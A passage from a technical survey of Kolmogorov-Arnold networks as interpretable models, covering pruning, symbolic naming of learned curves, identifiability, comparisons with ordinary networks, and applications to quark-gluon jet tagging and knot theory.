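The last layer of the running function shows why the size penalty is not enough. If one edge carries the whole exponential, its average size is 1.85, the mean of f. If five hidden nodes all compute the same sum and each outer edge carries a fifth of the exponential, the total is still 1.85, but the entropy rises from 0 to log 5, or 1.61. The size penalty also counts the duplicate curves in the first layer, but training can remove most of that penalty by shrinking those curves and stretching the outer ones to compensate. This rescaling does not reduce the entropy, which depends only on proportions. Liu and colleagues found many duplicate curves when they tested this function without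 the entropy penalty.

**2. Prune.** Each hidden node gets two scores:

incoming score = the largest |φ|₁ among the edges entering the node

outgoing score = the largest |φ|₁ among the edges leaving it

The software keeps a node only if its incoming and outgoing scores both exceed a threshold, which is 0.01 by default. In the exact [2, 1, 1] solution, the hidden node has an incoming score of 0.64, from the sine, and an outgoing score of 1.85. The other four nodes of the trained network fall below the threshold, so pruning leaves [2, 1, 1].

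**3. Name the curves.** The analyst now has three plots, which look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Symbolification replaces each curve with a named function. The learned curve may be shifted, stretched or upside down, because the next layer can compensate, so the software fits four constants for each candidate function g:

φ(x) ≈ c × g(ax + b) + d

It searches over a grid of values for a and b and finds c and d by linear regression. An analyst who does not recognise a curve can ask for a ranked list of candidate functions from a library. A close fit does not prove that the chosen function is the right one, since 8.17 × (1 − cos(0.5y)) stays within 0.006 of y² between −1 and 1.

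**4. Refit the constants.** The three named functions have 12 constants in total, and training now adjusts only these. If the functions are correct and the data contain no noise, the error can fall to the limit of the computer's precision. Noisy data stop the error from falling below the noise level, which makes this a much weaker check on the functions.

**5. Print the formula.** The software combines the pieces and, for the running function, returns 1.0 × exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

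The procedure doesn't always go this smoothly, even on this function. Liu and colleagues report that an unlucky random seed can leave the network larger than necessary. A grid with too few intervals can also make the result harder to read, because the network combines several crude curves to approximate one detailed curve.

*KAN 2.0* (2024), which extended the method and its software package, pykan, identifies a weakness in the size scores. A large curve may have no effect on the output if the curves after it are nearly flat, and in networks trained on the running function, many first-layer edges looked active for this reason. The replacement score works backwards from the output, which has a score of 1:

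edge score = score of the node it enters × (standard deviation of the edge's values / standard deviation of that node's values)

A node's score is the sum of the scores of the edges leaving it. For the exact [2, 1, 1] solution with uniform inputs, x scores 0.92 and y scores 0.39. These scores rank the inputs over the whole dataset. Unlike Shapley values, they do not divide a prediction among the inputs, and they do not account for the shape of the later curves.

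### Multiplication nodes

A network that only adds has to multiply indirectly, and the result can be hard to recognise. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on xy, its curves corresponded to 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). The network trained on the same task for *KAN 2.0* used an identity containing (x − y)² instead. Both networks are correct, but a reader needs some algebra to see that they are multiplying. For positive inputs, a network can also compute xy as exp(log x + log y), which needs only one hidden node.

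*KAN 2.0* therefore adds nodes that multiply. An ordinary KAN layer first computes its sums, and the network then passes some on unchanged and multiplies others in pairs. The multiplication step has no parameters, so the same penalties still apply. Trained on xy, the new network used one multiplication node, and all its curves were straight lines.

The extra operation also allows other ways to write the same function. The running function equals exp(sin(πx)) × exp(y²), so a single multiplication node with those two curves represents it exactly. This version has fewer layers of curves, but each curve is a composite function that a library of simple functions does not contain. The analyst would have to take the logarithm of each curve first, or fit a small KAN to it.

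### As the predictor or as a copy of another model

When a KAN is the predictor, its curves explain the predictions exactly until someone replaces a curve with a named function. *KAN 2.0* gives an example from the mechanics of elastic materials. The inputs are nine numbers, F₁₁ to F₃₃, that describe how a simulated material deforms, and the output is one component of the resulting stress.

The researchers first converted a known approximate law for small deformations into a KAN, which gave an error of 0.01. Training reduced this to 0.006. They then guessed that the change in volume mattered and added the determinant |F|, which measures it, as an input. Further training brought the error to 0.0002, and naming the curves gave

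0.42 × (F₁₁² + F₁₂² + F₁₃² − 1) + 0.28 × log|F|

with an error of 3 × 10⁻¹¹. This is the law that generated the data, with its constants rounded.

Some KANs used as predictors are not meant to be read this way. Users of the KAN version of ViaSHAP, for example, read the Shapley attributions it outputs rather than its curves.

When a KAN is trained to imitate another model, its curves describe that model only as accurately as the KAN imitates it. Replacing the curves with symbolic functions adds a second approximation.

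*KAN 2.0* describes training a KAN to copy an ordinary network, although the purpose was precision. The researchers wanted a change of time coordinate that simplifies the equations for space around a black hole. An ordinary network found a smooth solution with an error of about 10⁻⁸. A KAN trained directly on the equations got stuck at an error of 10⁻³ because it had learned the solution with the opposite sign on one side of a certain radius. Either sign is valid, as long as it stays the same throughout the solution. The researchers then trained the KAN on the ordinary network's outputs, which gave it a smooth starting point, and refined its grid to 1,000 intervals, bringing the error down to 10⁻¹⁵.

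A faithful copy would have kept the original network's error of 10⁻⁸. The finished KAN solves the physical problem better, so it does not exactly describe the network it copied. Someone who wants to explain the original network should stop training once the copy is faithful, rather than improve it further against the real data or equations.

### Can a person correct a KAN step by step?

Liu and colleagues argue that KANs have an advantage over symbolic regression even where both could find the formula. In their view, when symbolic regression fails, a user cannot tell what went wrong. A KAN displays its curves at every stage, so a user can fix one of them, retrain and see whether the error rises.

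The criticism of symbolic regression is too strong. PySR returns a whole Pareto front, which can include partly correct formulas such as exp(sin(3.14x)) for the running function, and its users can change the settings and search again. The criticism is still partly right, since the wrong formulas PySR returned in *ERBench* usually shared little with the right ones.

The evidence that people can successfully correct KANs is also limited. Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical student, Alice, who studies electrons in a chain of atoms. Depending on the conditions, an electron's wave either spreads along the chain or stays in one place, and the task is to find a formula for the boundary. In one model the correct boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the chain. After Alice restricts the curves to straight lines and parabolas, the KAN gives

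1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

which classifies 99.0 per cent of cases correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest crossing out the small terms and rounding the rest. Dividing by 22.6 so that λ has a coefficient of 2 shows how far this goes. The αE term becomes 0.93αE, close to the truth, but the constant becomes −2.41 instead of −2. Alice would find the right terms, but would have to refit the constants after removing the others.

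A second model of the chain is harder. Its true boundary is E + exp(p) − λ cosh(p) = 0, where p controls how quickly the links between atoms weaken with distance.

| What the user decides | Accuracy of the resulting formula |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the software names every curve | 97.1% |
| Prune the network further first | 97.7% |
| Also fix some curves as linear or quadratic | 97.7% |
| Also use cosh for the curves that depend on p | 96.6% |
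| Use quadratics for those curves instead | 95.4% |
| The true formula, for comparison | 98.6% |

The formulas become shorter as the user makes more decisions, but none has the correct form, even when Alice guesses the cosh, which is a large hint. The true formula multiplies λ by cosh(p), and this network had no multiplication nodes, so it had to imitate the product with squares of sums. An analyst without the true formula could easily mistake one of these results for a law, because they classify nearly as many cases correctly as the true formula does.

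Some of the corrections in *KAN 2.0* worked better. One network was trained to compute the relativistic mass m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), with two extra inputs, v/c and 1/√(1 − v²/c²). After training it used both, although only the second is needed. The researchers removed each extra input in turn and retrained from the same saved version. The error was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ without the second input and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ without the first, which clearly favoured the correct structure. Researchers can run this kind of test without knowing anything about the answer beyond the two hypotheses.

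In another case, a KAN learned the kinetic energy of a particle moving near the speed of light, and the researchers tried to match one of its curves to a known function. The correct function, x^(−1/2), was among the top five candidates, but x^(1/2) fitted slightly better. They could reject x^(1/2) because they knew the energy must grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light.

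Prior knowledge can also make the result worse. For another component of the stress in the elastic material, the researchers again started from the approximate law. The final formula added only small corrections to that law and had an error of 0.007. Starting from random curves gave the correct formula, with an error of 6 × 10⁻⁹.

These examples support part of the original argument by showing that the intermediate steps of a KAN are visible and that retraining can expose a bad correction. But the researchers knew the answers, and Alice is fictional. A fair comparison would give a KAN to one group of people who do not know the formula and a program such as PySR to another, then count how often each group finds it.

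A KAN has a clearer advantage when the function contains a part that the analyst would not think to include in a search. Liu and colleagues trained one on exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function, a decaying wave that is common in physics but absent from most operator lists. Symbolic regression cannot find this formula unless the analyst supplies J₀. The KAN learned the wave as a numerical curve, so an analyst could see its shape without knowing its name. An analyst who recognised it could then add J₀ to the operator list and use symbolic regression to search for the complete formula.

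## Limits of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks as explanations

Analysts usually read a KAN's curves to learn about the function, for example that the output depends on the square of y. This conclusion is safe only if every KAN with the same output would have essentially the same curve. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine a model's internal parts or only its overall output.

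### Which curves the data determine

Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, proved that the best-fitting KAN with one hidden layer approaches the true function as the sample grows, if that function has the form of a KAN with smooth curves. But the individual curves in the fitted network need not converge.

The simplest reason is rescaling. If every curve entering a hidden node is multiplied by a number a, the next curve can cancel the change by dividing its input by a. These three networks all compute f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²), where u is the sum at the hidden node:

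| a | Curves for x and y | Last curve | u at (0.5, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sin(πx) and y² | exp(u) | 2 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 2 sin(πx) and 2y² | exp(u/2) | 4 | 7.39 |
| −1 | −sin(πx) and −y² | exp(−u) | −2 | 7.39 |

In the last network, the parabola for y opens downwards, yet the output rises as y moves away from zero. As the sample grows, the best fit could alternate between the first network and the last, so its curves would keep turning upside down even as its error shrank towards zero.

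Rescaling does little harm to symbolification because symbolification already fits a scale and a shift to every curve. But because of rescaling, readers cannot interpret the direction of a first-layer curve without checking the curves after it.

Other ambiguities change the shapes of the curves themselves. If a hidden node receives only one input, the same function can be split between the curves before and after it in many ways. A network can compute exp(x³) as a cube followed by an exponential, or as the straight line u = x followed by exp(u³). A network can also compute sin(πx) + y² as the sum of two hidden nodes, sin(πx) + 5x³ + y² and −5x³. The penalties in training discourage such redundant terms, but they do not always lead to the same solution. For example, the two networks in the previous section multiplied x by y through different identities.

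Liu, Chatzi and Lai proved that the curves are determined, apart from scale and shifts, in one case. The network must have a single hidden node that adds, at least two of the curves entering it must not be flat, and the last curve must always rise or always fall. When the curves are smooth, a short calculation shows why. Write the function as g(p(x) + q(y)). Its slopes in x and y are g′ × p′(x) and g′ × q′(y), so dividing one by the other eliminates the last curve:

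(slope in x) / (slope in y) = p′(x) / q′(y)

For the running function, this ratio is π cos(πx)/(2y). Suppose another network of the same kind computes the same function with curves P and Q. The ratios must agree, so P′(x)/p′(x) = Q′(y)/q′(y). The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both must equal some constant a. Therefore P = ap + b and Q = aq + c for some constants b and c.

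The running function meets these conditions because the exponential always rises. Any [2, 1, 1] KAN of this kind that computes it exactly must contain a sine and a parabola, possibly stretched, shifted or inverted. This is a good reason to prune a network to one hidden node when accuracy allows. The conditions that would determine the curves for two or more additive nodes are still an open question. Even with one node, the result applies only to exact agreement, so a KAN fitted to imperfect data can still learn a near-copy, such as the cosine that approximated y² in the previous section.

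The data also cannot determine the parts of a curve where no data fall. The values arriving at a hidden node often leave parts of the next curve's grid almost empty, and fitting can produce very large coefficients there. Liu, Chatzi and Lai demonstrated this with a deliberately oversized network and 400 data points, where removing the limits on the network's coefficients raised the error on new data by a median factor of 18. A plot of a curve should therefore mark the range that the data covered.

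### Why the error rate does not depend on the number of inputs

The same paper shows how quickly the overall fit improves. If each curve has r derivatives, the mean squared error after n observations falls at least as fast as

n^(−2r/(2r+1))

apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of inputs, d, does not appear in the exponent. For smooth functions in general, the best possible rate in the worst case is n^(−2r/(2r+d)). With r = 2 and 20 inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as much data at the general rate, but only about 2.4 times as much at the KAN rate.

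No method, including KANs, can beat the general rate for all smooth functions. The faster rate comes from assuming that the target is a KAN with a fixed number of hidden nodes, which reduces the task to estimating a fixed set of one-variable curves. The theorem also concerns the network with the lowest possible training error, which ordinary training may not find.

The simulations used targets that satisfied the assumption. As the number of inputs rose from 5 to 20, the KAN's exponent stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1, while that of kernel ridge regression, a general smoothing method, fell from 0.95 to 0.18. With five inputs, an ordinary network improved with more data about as quickly as the KAN did, but its error was typically 123 times larger. The researchers had given the KAN the correct structure, a single additive node, while the ordinary network had to learn it. The experiment therefore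 measures how much a correct assumption helps, but an analyst with real data rarely knows whether the assumption is correct.

### Unstable names for the curves

The usual software chooses a function for each curve separately. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this. Several functions may fit a curve almost equally well, so a different random seed or grid can change which one is chosen. A small mismatch in one curve can also cause a large error after later curves transform it.

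Their alternative judges each candidate by its effect on the whole network:

1. Select the most important curve that does not yet have a name.
2. Replace it with one candidate function, train the whole network for 100 steps and record the error on validation data.
3. Restore the network and try the next candidate.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest error, then move on to the next curve.

Sovrano and colleagues tested this on ten Feynman equations with a library of 25 functions. Starting from one standard configuration, they varied the network's width, the penalty's strength, the number of pruning rounds and the random seed, one at a time. The median error improved most on the friction equation, which multiplies two inputs. The table gives the median squared error on test data over all the settings except the seeds.

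| Form of the learned curves | Naming curves one at a time | Judging candidates in the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Splines | 9.49 | 0.0331 |
| Radial basis functions | 1.03 | 0.0212 |

The headline comparison, in which the error falls from 9.49 to 0.0212, combines the new procedure with a switch from splines to sums of bell-shaped bumps. With splines in both cases, the new procedure still reduces the error by a factor of nearly 300, to 0.0331. It therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the further drop to 0.0212 could be chance.

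Judging candidates in the whole network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. On the other three, naming curves one at a time did best when the network used the bell-shaped bumps, although the differences on one were not statistically significant. The choice of seed could greatly affect the error. On one equation, the standard procedure's error averaged 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the new procedure's averaged 0.74.

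These results support the claim that the new procedure avoids very bad formulas, but they do not establish that it finds the right ones. Sovrano and colleagues mainly measured prediction error and inspected the formulas only informally. The comparison also gave the methods unequal amounts of computation. Trying 25 candidates for 100 steps each takes 2,500 steps per curve, whereas a whole stage of ordinary training took 200. The study did not test heavy noise or combinations of unusual settings, and it switched off the standard procedure's preference for simple functions.

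To reduce computation, Sovrano and colleagues also trained networks in which every connection started as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions, then gradually removed the functions with low weights. This method was less reliable. On two equations, no run succeeded at the standard settings, possibly because pruning removed useful functions before the weights had settled.

### Building named functions into training

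*Symbolic—KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of choosing functions during training further. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a function to it. This function starts as a mixture of functions from a library, and training gradually concentrates the mixture on one of them. The software then discards the rest, and a final round of training adjusts the constants. The result resembles an ordinary network in which every unit has its own named function.

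The method recovered x² from data, but its larger examples are hard to read. In one of them, a network with four layers of six units learned sin³(6x), the solution of a reaction-diffusion equation. On the interval from −2 to 2, 13 of the 24 units became sines or cosines, and the others became exponentials, squares and straight lines. On the interval from −4 to 4, 21 units became sines or cosines. Both versions were accurate, with relative errors of 0.06 and 0.9 per cent. The method found the right family of functions, but its formula was far from the simplest one, because sin³(6x) equals 0.75 sin(6x) − 0.25 sin(18x), which needs only two sines in a single layer. Faroughi and colleagues had switched off the removal of unneeded units in this test.

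Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, let each curve combine named functions, polynomial and wave terms, and a spline. Each of these has a gate that training can open or close. The spline remains available for shapes that the named functions cannot express. Training minimises

½ log(mean squared error) + β × k × log(n)/(2n)

where k is the expected number of parameters behind open gates, n is the number of training examples and β is usually 1. In their test on the strength of concrete, n was 659. A named function, which counts as one parameter, was therefore worth keeping if it lowered the squared error by about 1 per cent. A spline, which counts as 15, had to lower it by about 14 per cent.

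Bagrow and Bongard measure success by symbolic fidelity, the share of active curves that a short expression can match within a chosen tolerance. In the last column below, which uses the strictest limit on length, a curve counts as matched only if a single named function explains at least 99 per cent of its variance. Each cell gives the median for a standard KAN, then for the new method.

| Data | Active curves | R² on test data | Curves that one named function matches |
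|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise | 30, 26 | 0.911, 0.912 | 14%, 33% |
| Concrete strength | 448, 61 | 0.915, 0.894 | 26%, 82% |
| Power plant output | 25, 16 | 0.932, 0.937 | 13%, 50% |
| Superconductors | 30, 16 | 0.696, 0.682 | 3%, 25% |

The standard KAN's 448 curves include every connection in the network, so ordinary pruning might have closed some of the gap. The new models were also more plausible in some respects. Concrete normally gains strength as it ages, but the standard KAN predicted a noticeable loss at some age for 63.5 per cent of recipes, compared with 8.8 per cent for the new method. The two methods used different training objectives, so the named functions may not be the cause of this difference.

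Pushing a model to use few terms can also remove something essential. A standard KAN with a multiplication node fitted the function sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 almost perfectly, while the new method's median R² was 0.80. In a simulated ecosystem whose populations vary chaotically, models trained with the full penalty typically failed to reproduce the chaos, although they still predicted one step ahead accurately.

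### Pruning with Shapley values

Researchers normally prune a Kolmogorov-Arnold network before matching its learned functions to symbolic formulas, so an unreliable pruning score affects every later step. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, point out that the usual software calculates a node's importance from the data that last passed through the network. The same node in the same network can therefore get different scores on different input ranges.

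ShapKAN, a method from Fan and colleagues, treats the hidden nodes in a layer as players and removes those with the smallest Shapley values. The value of a coalition is the network's average output when only its nodes are connected. They tested the method on four functions, including exp(sin(πx) + y²). For each, they trained KANs with five hidden nodes on inputs from −1 to 1 and scored the nodes on the whole range and on each half. Over 50 runs, ShapKAN's rankings were much more stable than the standard ones. When both methods removed the same number of nodes and the networks were retrained, ShapKAN's choices consistently led to lower test error.

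The definition can undervalue important nodes, a weakness that these tests may not reveal. In a KAN with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of one curve per hidden node, so a node adds the same amount to every coalition. Its Shapley value is therefore the average height of its outgoing curve. Suppose a network computes sin(πx) + y² with one node for each term. With inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the sine averages zero and y² averages one third, so the method would remove the sine first, even though the sine accounts for 85 per cent of the variance. A value function based on prediction error would avoid this mistake. Fan and colleagues mention this option but did not choose it because it needs known outcomes.

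### KANs inside a larger search

*KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025) uses small KANs as one step in a symbolic regression program. The program can first try a list of simple formulas, such as products and ratios of the inputs. If none fits, it trains a KAN with a single addition or multiplication unit, then adds more units. It can also split the problem into smaller ones or transform the output, and it uses deeper KANs only as a last resort. When choosing a symbolic function for a learned curve, it can multiply each candidate's squared error by 5 for every extra point of complexity, so a function that is one point more complex must reduce the error at least fivefold.

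The program splits a problem using AI Feynman's test for sums and products, which relies on the outputs of a helper network. For the running function, the outputs at (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) are both 2.72. Adding the two effects predicts 2.72 + 2.72 − 1 = 4.44 at (0.5, 1), while multiplying them gives the correct value, 7.39.

Noise makes this test less strict because it raises the helper network's error, and the program accepts any split whose error is less than ten times that. For the running function, the wrong split has an average error of about 0.33, so it would pass if the helper's average error exceeded 0.033. The program would still choose the product, because it fits better. If a function has no exact split to choose instead, the program could divide it wrongly.

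Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez report that KAN-SR recovers formulas as well as or better than earlier methods on a version of the Feynman equations with realistic ranges and irrelevant inputs. This result supports the program as a whole but does not show how much the KANs contribute, because the list of simple formulas and the splitting tests can solve part of a problem before any KAN is trained.

### Accuracy and cost compared with ordinary networks

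Early enthusiasm for KANs rested partly on claims that they were more accurate than ordinary networks. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two with the same number of parameters or amount of computation. The ordinary networks generally did better, except at fitting formulas.

A newer comparison favours KANs, but it does not match the sizes of the networks. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network on 12 classification datasets. The KANs were more accurate on nine of them, and their accuracy averaged 1.8 percentage points higher across all 12. The table shows four of the datasets.

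| Data | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, KAN | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employability | 62.1% | 66.9% | 433 and 7,012 | 0.9 and 48 seconds |
| Mushrooms | 81.8% | 85.1% | 2,209 and 36,760 | 2 and 629 seconds |
| Yeast proteins | 39.5% | 47.6% | 586 and 9,352 | 0.6 and 56 seconds |
| Enron emails | 9.1% | 6.4% | 139,957 and 745,888 | 3 seconds and 2 hours |

On the nine datasets where each case has one label, the KANs and the ordinary networks both had two hidden layers of 16 units. Toledo and colleagues describe the networks as equivalent in parameters, but by their own count the KANs had about 16 times as many. On the employability data, an ordinary network with two layers of about 78 units would have matched the KAN's total. The study also used fixed, untuned settings and applied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, only to the ordinary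 networks. Switching off a fifth of the units may hold back a network with only 16 per layer.

The study therefore shows what users can expect from these default settings, but it cannot separate the benefit of learned curves from the benefit of a larger model. For someone who wants an explanation, a small difference in accuracy matters less than whether the KAN is small enough to read, and the larger KANs in this comparison were too big to read.

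### How many curves a person can read

The number of curves a person can read has no established limit and depends heavily on how the curves are connected. In a single-layer KAN, no input's curve changes the meaning of another, so a reader can study each one separately and can manage twenty of them.

A hidden layer removes this independence. If pⱼ is the curve from an input x to hidden node j, and gⱼ is the curve from that node to the output, the effect of a small change in x is

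Σⱼ gⱼ′(uⱼ) × pⱼ′(x)

where uⱼ is the sum arriving at node j. Each gⱼ′ depends on all the inputs that reach the node. With one hidden node, as in the running function, there is a single product to follow. With 32 hidden nodes there can be 32, some of which may cancel, and a second hidden layer of the same width raises the number to 1,024.

The number of curves also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network of the shape in Kolmogorov's theorem, [n, 2n + 1, 1], has 15 curves for two inputs, 231 for ten and 20,301 for a hundred. Pruning and the newer training methods can remove many of them, but Bagrow and Bongard note that the complete formula can be too cumbersome to read even if every remaining curve has a simple name.

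Their concrete model had 32 hidden nodes, but an analyst can still explain part of what a network this size does. To explain why the model's predicted strength rises with age, they chose one recipe and plotted the contributions of the four nodes that responded most. One node accounted for 14.2 of the 24.7 megapascals gained between day 3 and day 365. Its contribution rises more and more slowly over that period, but its formula for age combines a straight line with two wave terms, so a reader who saw only the formula might expect the strength to rise and fall in cycles. The plots are a useful explanation of one recipe over one range of ages, but they do not describe the whole model.

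## Two problems explained by more than one method

Most tests of these methods use functions whose formula is already known. But researchers have applied several of the methods to one research problem in particle physics and another in knot theory. The results show what each method added and how much work people still had to do.

### Quark jets and gluon jets

When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, the quarks and gluons that fly out each turn into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Physicists want to know whether a quark or a gluon started a jet, because the processes they are looking for often produce a different mix of quark and gluon jets than the background does. Gluons carry a larger strong-force charge, so they radiate more, and their jets tend to be wider and contain more particles. Quark and gluon jets still overlap a great deal in these properties, and in precise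 calculations even the definition of a quark jet becomes ambiguous.

Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, studied ParticleNet, a network that distinguishes quark jets from gluon jets. They trained it on 400,000 simulated jets, half from quarks and half from gluons. Its input is a list of up to 100 particles, each with a direction, momentum, energy and type. The network updates its description of each particle using the descriptions of that particle's nearest neighbours. It then averages the descriptions over all the particles and converts the average into a probability that the jet came from a quark. ParticleNet-Lite, the compact version in the study, describes each jet with 64 numbers at the averaging step. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random quark jet above a random gluon jet, is 0.902.

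Vent and colleagues first examined the 64 numbers directly, using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most from jet to jet. A classifier using only the first combination had an AUROC of 0.879, and five combinations were enough to match the whole network. The first combination was strongly correlated with the number of particles in the jet. It must also contain other information, because a classifier using only the particle count reached about 0.84, and adding a measure of the variety of particle types raised this only to 0.849.

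Vent and colleagues calculated the study's Shapley values and formulas for small ordinary networks, not for ParticleNet-Lite. They trained these networks separately on summary quantities that physicists compute from a jet. The small networks learned the same task as ParticleNet-Lite but from different inputs, so explaining them explains ParticleNet-Lite only to the extent that both work in the same way.

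### The sign of the jet width

The first small network had four inputs:

- the particle count
- the width, which is the particles' average distance from the jet's axis, weighted by momentum
- p_TD, which is high when a few particles carry most of the momentum
- C₀.₂, which combines the momenta and separations of every pair of particles

Vent and colleagues explained the model's predictions with KernelSHAP, using marginal averages, which ignore correlations between inputs. Narrow jets usually come from quarks, yet a low width received a negative attribution, meaning it moved the prediction towards "gluon".

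A linear score with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the count n and the width w are standardised and normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8, and the network's score for "quark" is −2n + w. A narrow jet with w = −1 has n = −0.8 on average, which gives a score of 0.6, so the network correctly treats it as quark-like. The marginal rule attributes 1.6 to the count and −1 to the width. The conditional rule attributes 0.48 to the count and 0.12 to the width, because a narrow jet probably has few particles.

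Vent and colleagues blame the negative sign on the assumption that the inputs are independent. In the linear example, however, the marginal value describes the network correctly, because the score falls if the width decreases and the count stays the same. Their account of the real network suggests something similar, because the network had learned that narrow jets with many particles tend to be gluon jets. The negative sign misleads a physicist who takes it to mean that narrow jets usually come from gluons.

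To remove the problem, Vent and colleagues replaced the width with r_λ, a ratio of two weighted sums of the particles' distances from the axis. This ratio is nearly uncorrelated with the particle count. A network trained on the new inputs had a slightly higher AUROC (0.872 instead of 0.863), and the attributions for r_λ, the count and C₀.₂ now had the expected signs.

The repair was incomplete because other correlations remained. p_TD is strongly correlated with the count, so its attributions were still unreliable. C₀.₂ ranked above the count, which physicists expect to matter most, and its attributions changed direction when Vent and colleagues used a larger set of correlated inputs.

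The ranking agreed with the principal components only after the inputs were reduced to three nearly uncorrelated ones. These were chosen to imitate the components, so the agreement is weak evidence. The third input is also hard to picture. It is the product of a measure of how evenly the particles share the momentum and a ratio of two pair correlations, with the parts related to count and width subtracted. Each change of inputs also required a new network, so the clearer attributions do not explain the original network.

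### Formulas for the particle count

Vent and colleagues trained another network on the particle count alone and used PySR to fit formulas to its output. The table shows four of these formulas, where n is the number of particles. The last three columns give each formula's predicted probability of a quark jet for three values of n.

| Formula | Complexity | AUROC | Calibration error | n = 25 | n = 40 | n = 70 |
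|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7/n | 3 | 0.839 | 11.3 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| tanh(22.3/n) | 4 | 0.839 | 12.2 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| tanh(850.9/n²) | 5 | 0.839 | 3.4 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.94 tanh(21,036 × (0.005 + 1/n)³) | 9 | 0.839 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

Every formula in the table has the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Each formula falls as n rises, so they all rank the jets from fewest particles to most. Any other decreasing function of n, such as −n, would also score 0.839. Similarly, exp(sin(πx) + y²) and sin(πx) + y² rank any set of points identically.

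Calibration error measures the gap, in percentage points, between the predicted probability and the actual share of quark jets among jets with similar scores. The formula 17.7/n is too low for jets with few particles and too high for jets with many, and below 18 particles it gives a probability above 1. The longer formulas correct the shape of the curve.

A physicist who wants to select the most quark-like jets can therefore just count the particles. The longer formulas help someone who needs a probability, for example to estimate how many of 1,000 selected jets came from quarks. These formulas are calibrated for equal numbers of quark and gluon jets, so if gluon jets were more common, the predicted quark probabilities would be too high, though the ranking would be just as good.

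Vent and colleagues included tanh because it keeps the score within limits, and chose it after comparing several alternatives. It has no special physical meaning here. Without such a ready-made function, the search would have needed 19 nodes to build the usual S-shaped curve.

### Formulas with several inputs

Vent and colleagues next fitted formulas to networks with two inputs, one of which was always the particle count. The count alone gave an AUROC of 0.84.

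| Second input | AUROC on its own | AUROC with the count |
|---|---|---|
| r_λ | 0.637 | 0.860 |
| Variety of particle types | 0.599 | 0.849 |
| C₀.₂ | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| p_TD | 0.807 | 0.844 |
| Evenness of momentum sharing | 0.828 | 0.844 |

The count worked best when paired with r_λ, one of the weakest inputs on its own. The evenness of momentum sharing was much better than r_λ alone but added little to the count, because it mostly repeats the same information. Selecting inputs by their individual scores would therefore have favored evenness over r_λ, the more useful addition.

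Finally, they gave the search seven inputs and obtained

0.89 tanh³( 0.008C²/(p²(C − 0.29)²) − 0.008Sr + 0.56/n ) + 0.061

where C is C₀.₂, p is p_TD, S is the variety of particle types, r is r_λ and n is the particle count in hundreds. Its AUROC was 0.874, the same as that of the network it was fitted to. That network received most of its inputs in their natural units, which may have held it back, since an earlier network with the same seven quantities reached 0.884. ParticleNet-Lite, at 0.902, is better than both. An equal AUROC also does not show that two models give each jet the same score. The formula gave more quark jets a score close to 1 than either its target network or ParticleNet-Lite did.

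Five runs of the search produced five different formulas, all with an AUROC of 0.874. They all use the same five inputs and leave out the evenness of momentum sharing and the share of energy carried by charged particles. The choice of inputs is therefore more reliable than any particular term. Vent and colleagues interpret the product Sr as evidence that the variety of particles and the pattern of radiation act together, but the third formula does not contain this product.

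They also tested the models on jets from Herwig, a simulator that uses a different model of how quarks and gluons turn into observable particles. AUROC fell to 0.801 for the formula, 0.796 for the small network and 0.804 for ParticleNet-Lite, whose lead over the formula shrank from 0.028 to 0.003. Real jets could differ from both simulations.

### From attribution to a theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two loops count as the same knot if one can be moved into the shape of the other without cutting it. Mathematicians distinguish knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is moved. One is the signature, an even whole number that carries information about surfaces in four dimensions. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Nobody had connected the signature with this geometry.

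Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict the signature from geometric invariants. It was correct for 78 per cent of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent, and its errors were never larger than 2. To find out which inputs mattered, they calculated

rᵢ = the average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over the dataset

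where L is the network's loss and xᵢ is an input. This measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each input. Unlike Shapley values, the results have no sign and do not divide up a prediction.

Three inputs stood out, all describing the cusp, a region surrounding the knot. The cusp's surface is a flat torus that unfolds into a parallelogram. One side corresponds to a trip along the knot and has length λ. The other corresponds to a trip around the strand, and a complex number μ gives its length and direction. The three inputs were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A network trained on them alone did as well as the original.

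The attribution did not show how to combine these numbers. The mathematicians plotted the signature against the real part of μ, coloured the points by λ, and from this pattern came up with a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|²

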